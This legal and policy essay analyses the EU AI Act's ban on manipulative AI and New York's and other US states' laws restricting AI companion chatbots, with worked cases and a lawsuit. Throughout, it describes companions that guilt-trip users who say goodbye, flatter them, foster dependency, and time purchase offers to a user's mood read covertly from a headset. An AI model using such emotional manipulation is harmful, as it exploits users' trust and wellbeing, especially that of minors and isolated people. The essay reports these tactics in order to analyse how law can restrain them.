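Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, restricts how AI systems may influence people, whether or not the systems use protected data. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and cover only influence that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

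The fullest official explanation of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Four conditions that must hold together

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

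1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

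The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists the same conditions in *Prohibited practices*. The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the harm through the changed behaviour.

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to companion chatbots, whose messages users can read. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

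Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. According to the European Commission, to make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on a particular person instead, and this approach would often suit AI companions better.

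Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that use any technique to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The ban still requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but nobody has to show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, because these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

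Article 5(1)(b) does not list loneliness among the vulnerabilities it covers. The European Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) therefore protects an 80-year-old widower if a chatbot exploits his failing memory, but not if it exploits his grief. Article 5(1)(a) could still cover the exploitation of his grief if all four of its conditions are met.

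### Manipulation that nobody intended

Under the European Commission's reading, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" without any human intending it, so the ban can apply to a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training. The third condition is met by either an intention to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it, and the company doesn't have to intend harm.

This reading covers an algorithm that learns guilt-inducing farewells by trial and error. The ban exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Now that the audit of farewells is public, a companion-app company that had never tested how its app responds to goodbyes would find it hard to rely on this exception.

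### What the recital adds on brain-machine interfaces

Recital 29 names machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make manipulation easier. It mainly confirms that influence through such a device can fall under Article 5. It does not ban neural devices or lower the harm threshold for them, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

The European Commission gives the example of a computer game played through a headset that detects brain activity, in which AI secretly trains a player's brain to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details. The example fits the legal text awkwardly, because Article 5(1)(a) requires a harmful decision that the player would not otherwise have made, while the harm here comes from what she reveals.

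It is also unclear whether the ban covers direct brain stimulation. The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as stimuli delivered through sound, images or touch, and a current that weakened Maya's wish to leave would be none of these. Still, the Act's phrase "beyond a person's consciousness" seems broad enough to include it. The ban does not cover medical stimulation with valid consent, since Recital 29 exempts lawful treatment. The Commission would allow even subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents.

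### Persuasion, manipulation and companions

The European Commission describes persuasion as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert, exploits weaknesses and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can change the classification. For example, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it works transparently and the learner freely agrees to it. This allows for the half of cognitive liberty that concerns using technology to alter one's own mind.

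But Article 5 does not ban all manipulation. In another of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The example does not mention consent, which is odd because the ban's stated aim is to protect autonomy. A smoker could reasonably object to secret influence on his mind even if he was glad to have quit.

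Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI companion may fall under the ban if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and potentially causes harm such as suicidal behaviour. It falls outside the ban if its human-like design and emotion-sensing only make it more appealing and engaging, without manipulation likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The Commission does not say when attachment becomes unhealthy, which is what the maker of an ordinary companion app most needs to know. It is stricter about children, because a companion that simulates emotions can distort their understanding of human relationships.

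The European Commission notes that psychological harm may build up before anyone notices it, and lists cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant. Short-term, reversible effects may count for less "unless they occur frequently". An authority could therefore consider all of one user's goodbyes over a year together, rather than one at a time.

It is less clear whether an authority could add up small harms to different people. The number of people affected is relevant, but the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. If an app delayed ten million people by five minutes each, they would lose about 95 years in total. On the more natural reading of the guidelines, this would not be significant harm, because each person would lose only five minutes.

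### A guilt trip and a well-timed offer

Two invented cases show how the conditions might work. The results are analysis, not a ruling.

In the first, a woman tells her AI companion that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely all night and asks how she can leave it like this. She feels guilty and stays for five minutes.

In the second, she wears an EEG headset she bought to track her concentration. A shopping app uses the readings to estimate her mood, without telling her. It waits until she seems tired and low, then offers her a €3,000 course on credit, and she buys it.

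| Condition | Guilt at the goodbye | Timed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since a false claim of loneliness plays on her guilt | Probably, since a hidden reading picks a weak moment |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Doubtful | Yes, if she would not have bought the course at another time |
| Significant harm | No, for a single goodbye | Depends on her finances and whether she can cancel |
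| Likely result under Article 5(1)(a) | Outside the ban | Possibly prohibited |

The companion's goodbye message changed the user's behaviour, because she had decided to leave and then stayed. But she knew what time it was and could have closed the app, so it is hard to argue that the message appreciably impaired her ability to decide. That argument would be stronger if she believed that the companion really suffered, since her decision would then rest on false information, and weaker if she had asked for a clingy character.

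In any event, the case fails because the harm is too small. Even if the same thing happened every night for a year, she would lose about 30 hours, which still seems too little by itself. The result could change if she lost enough sleep to damage her health, or became so dependent that she stopped seeing friends. An authority would then have to show that the guilt trips, and not just the companion's general appeal, contributed to the damage. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues would be of little help to the authority because warmer chatbots had no average effect on emotional health, though the trial did not test pleas made when a user says goodbye.

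If the user were twelve, Article 5(1)(b) might apply. The authority would not need to show that the system had impaired the user's decision, and less harm would suffice. A single five-minute delay would probably still do too little harm.

The timed purchase closely resembles an example in the European Commission's guidelines, in which a hidden emotion recognition system offers higher-priced products when a consumer is most likely to buy. The Commission classifies this as manipulation, which helps the authority establish the second condition, but the authority must still establish the other two.

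To assess distortion, the authority could look at the company's sales tests. Suppose two in a hundred customers buy the course when the offer comes at a random moment, and six in a hundred buy it when the app times the offer using the headset's readings. The timing would then account for about four of every six purchases. Nobody could tell whether this woman would have bought the course anyway, but the authority can act on a likely effect. If the two rates were the same, the case would probably fail even though the company had meant to exploit her. An objective of distorting behaviour is not enough, because the text also requires the technique to cause a decision.

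A debt of €3,000 could be a significant harm to someone who earns €1,500 a month. It probably would not be for a wealthy customer, or for one who could cancel the next morning and get her money back. The same conditions would apply if the app estimated a customer's mood from her typing.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

Critics worry most about influence that builds up over many messages, each of which may be harmless. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Over months, the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people. Roeingh argues that the AI Act was not designed for such relationships. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU regulation insufficient for AI companions.

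The guidelines partly answer this criticism by letting an authority consider cumulative effects across the whole relationship. But the authority must still predict significant harm, and a company can profit from influence that never reaches that level. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, small manipulations will be both common and hard to address under Article 5.

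Covert influence is also difficult to prove. Anyone can complain to an authority, but people have no reason to complain if they do not know that an app timed an offer to their mood. The company holds most of the evidence, and a personalised system may treat every customer differently. Even Velez and colleagues, who wrote the secret instruction themselves, could barely detect its effect. The Act eases the burden somewhat by requiring only that harm be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed.

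Defenders of the threshold reply that a lower one would cover advertising, therapy and ordinary speech. Advertisers appeal to feelings all the time, and a chatbot that helps someone face a phobia may have to press her to do something she wants to avoid. A novelist's AI writing tool may produce a speech meant to make readers feel guilty. The European Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly, arguing that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

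This reply is more persuasive about penalties than about scope, because Article 5's other conditions already protect much of this activity. Advertising is not manipulative in itself under Recital 29, consent protects lawful therapy, and the article covers only AI systems, not a human friend who sulks when someone leaves. However, those protections depend on a definition of manipulation, which philosophers have not agreed on. A developer who offers a jealous vampire as a companion character could not be sure which of its lines were legal, and might remove it to be safe. It therefore makes sense to reserve the largest fines for serious harm and regulate smaller manipulations with milder penalties.

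### The law in December 2026

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Other laws also apply to AI companions. Italy, for instance, fined the maker of Replika under data protection law. But in May 2026 the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, according to the European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026).

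Article 50 of the AI Act, originally due to apply from August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission regards disclosure as a way to reduce deception, but accepts that a chatbot can still manipulate people who have seen the notice. The duty would do little in either invented case, because it would tell the woman that her companion is software, which she already knows, but not that its replies are meant to delay her or that the shop is reading her mood.

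The Commission has also proposed changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In a joint letter in February 2026, more than 80 organisations and experts urged members of Parliament to defend children's protections (Eurochild, 2026). The signatories objected that the proposal challenged key safeguards, including transparency requirements.

Consumer law may already protect people from small manipulations better than Article 5 does. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision, and it has no significant-harm threshold. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that lawyers now treat continuing to use a service as such a decision. A company whose app uses guilt to keep someone talking for five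 more minutes could therefore be breaking consumer law, even though the harm is too small for the AI Act's ban.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would write that interpretation into law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reviews the proposal. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", with no test of significant harm. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans such interfaces, but only on online platforms. The proposal would also recognise that a misfortune can make someone vulnerable if it is grave enough to impair their judgment, which could include a widower's grief.

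The proposal is less helpful in the case of the timed purchase. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits that ban. It only forbids advertisers from using especially sensitive data, such as health data, to target people. The case could therefore depend on whether an EEG headset's estimate of tiredness counts as health data, unless a court found the timing manipulative under Article 10.

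A second proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, addresses companions directly. Article 14 would require companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh explains that they also could not reuse what a child said in earlier conversations, except for safety reasons. The exception matters because a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts would be dangerous. The limit on memory may achieve less than the limit on simulated relationships, since memory hardly affected how adults felt about a chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Roeingh mainly doubts whether a provider can predict when attachment will turn into dependency.

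These two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) that a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act would have covered AI that simulates relationships to prolong conversations, and required companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Such switches rely on users to notice that they have a problem and then act on it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new prohibitions but thinks the published proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. By contrast, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also classify books and television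 as addictive.

Neither proposal is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the Digital Fairness Act. It would apply 12 months after it entered into force, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

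## New York's and other states' rules for AI companions

New York's new law on AI companions, S9051B, lists features that companies may not offer to minors. Unlike the EU's Article 5, it doesn't require anyone to show that a feature distorted a child's behaviour or caused significant harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The statute sets a start date of 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions an unexplained news report that it will start in June.

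### Twelve features that minors may not have

The statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". This seems to include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and apps like Replika. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so the law would probably cover a homework helper that can also discuss a pupil's friendships.

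The table groups the twelve restricted features by subject.

| Subject | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine |
| Relationships | Claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority |
| Emotional influence | Express personal opinions or make emotional appeals; flatter the user; bring up the user's emotions beyond answering a prompt |
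| Past confidences | Use health information or personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| Engagement | Put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults |
| Dangerous or sexual content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse; produce sexually explicit material |
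| Anything similar | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations |

Several of these restrictions also affect ordinary conversation. If a 15-year-old studying *Macbeth* asked a chatbot to play Lady Macbeth, it would be posing as a fictional human. If she asked which of two essay titles it preferred, the answer could count as a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

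The limit on past confidences responds to a fear many parents share. Megan Garcia (2025), whose son died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot, told US senators about memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". New York's limit, unlike the one in the EU's proposed KIDS Act, has no exception for safety. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, the statute appears to forbid the chatbot from using this on Tuesday. An earlier New York law still requires companions to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, and the attorney general could issue regulations on how the two laws apply together. Since memory barely affected attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the limit's main benefit is probably privacy.

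### A list compared with a general ban

The next table compares how New York's list and a general ban on harmful manipulation, such as Article 5, would treat messages sent to a 15-year-old. The results are analysis rather than court rulings, since no court has applied the New York law.

| Message | New York's list | A ban like Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll be so lonely if you go" | Banned | Banned only if it materially distorts her behaviour and significant harm is likely |
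| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Not clearly covered | Same test |
| "This is the best essay I've ever read" | Banned as flattery | Almost certainly allowed |
| "I'd pick the second title", when she asks | Probably banned as a personal opinion | Allowed |
| A factual-sounding product tip that a seller secretly paid for | Not clearly covered | Banned only if the deception is likely to cause significant harm |

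The list in S9051B is easier to enforce than Article 5. An investigator could open a test account as a teenager, say goodbye 200 times and count the replies in which the chatbot claims to be lonely, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with adult-style messages. That count could prove a violation in New York, while under Article 5 the authority would still have to prove distortion and likely harm. S9051B also does not use the word "manipulation", so judges can apply it without choosing among philosophers' definitions.

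However, the list bans some harmless remarks and misses some effective tactics. Promising "one more thing" prolonged conversations most in the farewell experiments, but it involves no claim about feelings, a relationship or an opinion. The item on engagement does not clearly cover it either, because it applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general could add the tactic by regulation. Companies could then look for another unlisted tactic, whereas a general ban would need no update.

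Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Her office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and can ask a court to make a company give up its profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. The statute does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each child once, a company that offered a banned feature to 1,000 children would face up to $25 million. Counting each message instead could make the maximum many times higher.

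### Proving that a user is an adult

A company may offer the twelve features only to users whose age it has checked and whom it does not know to be under 18. It must give everyone else, including adults whose age it hasn't checked, a version without those features.

Until New York's regulations on age checks are in force, companies must follow the rules in the statute itself. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough, although a company may believe someone who admits to being a minor. The company must offer at least two methods, one of which either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. For instance, it might offer a passport scan and an age estimate from a selfie. It may use the information it collects for the check only to determine age, and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires it to be kept.

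These rules reduce the loss of privacy but do not eliminate it. A widower who wants an AI companion must still show his face or documents to somebody, and he may not trust a promise to delete them. Software that estimates age also makes mistakes. If it mistook 3 per cent of adults for minors, a service with a million adult users in New York would have to ask 30,000 of them for further proof. Some might give up on a legal product to avoid a record linking them to it.

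Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by ITIF, opposes age checks for all users and proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would set the flag once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would not have to prove their age. This approach would burden adults less than New York's rule but protect fewer children, because it would work only if a parent set the flag. A child who turns to a chatbot because nobody at home is paying attention may be among the least likely to have one.

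Privacy regulators sometimes demand age checks themselves. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no system for checking ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante could punish Luka for unlawfully collecting what children confided without deciding whether Replika had manipulated anyone. But those grounds would not stop a company with lawful data practices from having its chatbot plead with users to stay.

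### California and the twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The New York law in this count is the earlier one, from 2025. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine states' laws will take effect in 2027.

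California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It requires less of companies than S9051B does, but it covers adults and lets injured users sue.

| | New York's S9051B | California's SB 243 | Common pattern in the twelve laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No separate notice, but chatbots may not pose as human to minors | Required if a user could be misled | Required, with stricter rules for minors in several states |
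| Crisis protocol | Left to the 2025 law | Required for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Required in all twelve |
| Protection of minors | Twelve restricted features | Limits on sexual content, and reminders to take breaks | Extra duties in ten states, generally including limits on sexual content and tools for parents |
| Engagement tactics | Restricted if they override safety guardrails | No general ban | Limits for minors on rewards and emotional manipulation |
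| Lawsuits by users | No | Yes | Only in some states |

The laws differ most in what triggers a company's duties to minors. Most apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia scales this requirement to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. That rule is harder to satisfy than a duty to take reasonable measures, because a language model can produce almost any text.

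All twelve laws require companies to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and to refer them to help. Oregon also requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user continues to express such thoughts after a referral. This addresses the danger that a user will ignore a hotline number and keep talking to the companion.

Whether users can sue is one of the main points of dispute. Most of the laws and bills surveyed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) would have attorneys general enforce them, while a significant minority would also let users sue. The survey lists California, Washington and New York as examples of states that include a right to sue, but S9051B's final text does not. An earlier version allowed private suits with punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*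 argued that such suits would create "unquantifiable litigation risk" and discourage useful products. Under the signed law, a family that believes a banned feature harmed their child can complain on the attorney general's website but cannot sue under this law, even if her office declines to bring a case.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second chatbot law, which requires developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits. It also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children, as Gluck explains in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. An audit could examine manipulative tactics that nobody has thought to list, if the auditor can see how the chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation with the same child.

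### What adults get

These laws mostly give adults information. Companies must tell them that they are talking to software and direct them to help in a crisis. Some states also forbid chatbots from posing as licensed therapists, and Colorado extends this to other professions, including lawyers and dietitians. Washington requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. The limits on emotional manipulation and engagement tactics generally protect only minors.

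MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours during a conversation. The reminder can interrupt a conversation that has gone on too long, but people cannot learn from it, or from the EU's chatbot notice, whether the company trained the companion to keep them talking.

S9051B gives no further protection to adults who pass the age check. Adults who refuse the check may get more protection, because if a company offers them an unverified version, that chatbot comes without flattery or emotional appeals. Some people might prefer this version, but the law does not require companies to offer it or to let verified adults choose it.

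General consumer law can also protect adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, ABC News reports. Such cases can cover conduct that no companion law mentions. But they take years and give uncertain guidance to a company designing a product now.

### Who shaped the bills

Technology companies and their trade associations influenced several of these laws. In California, they first opposed both SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned offering children companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several industry groups came to support SB 243 as an alternative after winning major concessions. Lawmakers removed independent audits, delayed some requirements and added exemptions for products such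 as video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for the bill. Newsom later signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

Two trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, while Common Sense Media reported about $94,000. These totals covered many bills, so they don't show how much went to lobbying on AI companions. SB 243's sponsor, Steve Padilla, defended the compromise by arguing that a bill protects nobody until it becomes law. The return of audits a year later gives his argument some support, since the weaker law did not prevent a stronger one.

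Similar bills appeared in six other states in early 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that they resembled an Oregon law but added provisions that helped companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also limited lawsuits and narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a minor. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors told Transformer what part the company had played in the original drafting. The similarities suggest coordination but don't prove that Google wrote the bills.

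Five of the six states had companion laws by September. According to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii's was the only one of the twelve laws without exceptions for business or other narrow uses. It passed despite opposition from NetChoice, a technology trade association that had called the bill vague and burdensome (NetChoice, 2026).

Advocacy groups also draft bills. In January 2026, three organisations published a model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), designed to withstand constitutional challenges. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S9051B with Common Sense Media and the office of Attorney General Letitia James, according to a New York State Senate press release. James's office therefore helped to write a law that it alone will enforce. Outside drafting by any group is a reason to read a bill closely, but a provision such as an exemption for embedded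 chatbots has to be judged by which children it leaves unprotected.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Before most of these laws existed, families had to rely on ordinary liability law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She argued, among other things, that the app was defective and had caused her son's death.

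The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. They compared the app's characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Legal Newsline.

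Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so her ruling did not establish that chatbot output lacks First Amendment protection. A trial court's opinion also does not bind other courts. She did find that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's "speech". This matters for cognitive liberty because an adult could have a right to hear from a companion even if the software has no right to speak.

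Free-speech advocates think Conway should have gone further. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises her refusal to treat the characters' comments and answers as speech. Their argument is strong where a company or user has written a character to express something, but weaker where a plea emerged from training and no person meant to express it. Even then, readers can value the words.

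Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, so no higher court resolved the question. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters. A settlement can compensate a family, but it gives other companies no ruling on which features made the product unsafe.

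S9051B restricts chatbots by what they express, so it could force courts to return to the free-speech question. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech. In 2025, it allowed Texas to require age checks on websites with a large amount of sexual material that is harmful to minors. New York's restriction on sexually explicit output therefore seems more likely to survive a court challenge than its restrictions on flattery and opinions. If a court strikes down one restriction, the others remain in force under the statute.

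### Losing a confidant

Some young people would lose support they value. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In March 2026, Hawaii's legislature heard about both the benefits and the dangers. The governor's Office of Wellness and Resilience quoted the American Psychological Association's warning that a chatbot may be some young people's "only private or psychologically safe outlet", particularly if their homes are unsafe. Another witness cited a survey in which more than 93 per cent of young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful.

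A teenager with nobody else to talk to could be worse off without a chatbot's advice, even though finding advice helpful does not show that it was good. Under S9051B, she can still ask a chatbot how to handle a panic attack, and it can respond to the feelings she describes, but it cannot ask the next day how she is or pretend to be her friend. The greater danger is that companies will exclude minors altogether to avoid penalties, and that she will move to an app with weaker safeguards.

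One argument for special limits on children's use of AI companions is that children are still developing. Hayashi (2026), Hawaii's superintendent of education, wants to keep relational chatbots away from students under 18 because they may not be mature enough to distinguish simulated empathy from real empathy. The state's mental health council added that a distressed young person may know that the chatbot is software but stop caring. Teenagers are also still learning how friendships work, and a companion that always agrees and never needs anything gives them poor practice. These are reasonable grounds for caution, although the trials described earlier mostly studied adults and cannot show how growing up with companions affects later relationships.

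### An adult's choice of companion

For adults, the main objection to these laws is paternalism, since cognitive liberty includes the freedom to choose a flattering or jealous companion. S9051B respects that choice in principle, since verified adults can still use every listed feature that other laws allow. In practice, companies may remove features for everyone because separate versions cost money and mistakes are expensive. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in the same month that the Garante first blocked the app from processing Italian users' data, partly over risks to minors. If the order prompted that decision, adults in other countries lost the feature because of an effort to protect children in Italy.

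But an adult's choice, like a minor's, is less free when she lacks information. Someone who picks a companion because it seems devoted to her has not agreed to the company tuning that devotion to lengthen her sessions unless she knows about it. Companies could disclose that aim without giving up any character or storyline. Leaving can also be harder than she expected when she signed up, since some apps plead with users who say goodbye, and attachment can grow even as the conversations become less enjoyable.

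They justify less interference with adults than with children. A law could require every companion to disclose commercial goals that shape its replies. It could also prohibit companions from trying to prolong a conversation after a clear goodbye, unless an adult user has chosen otherwise. None of the common requirements that Tobey and colleagues describe would give adults both protections.
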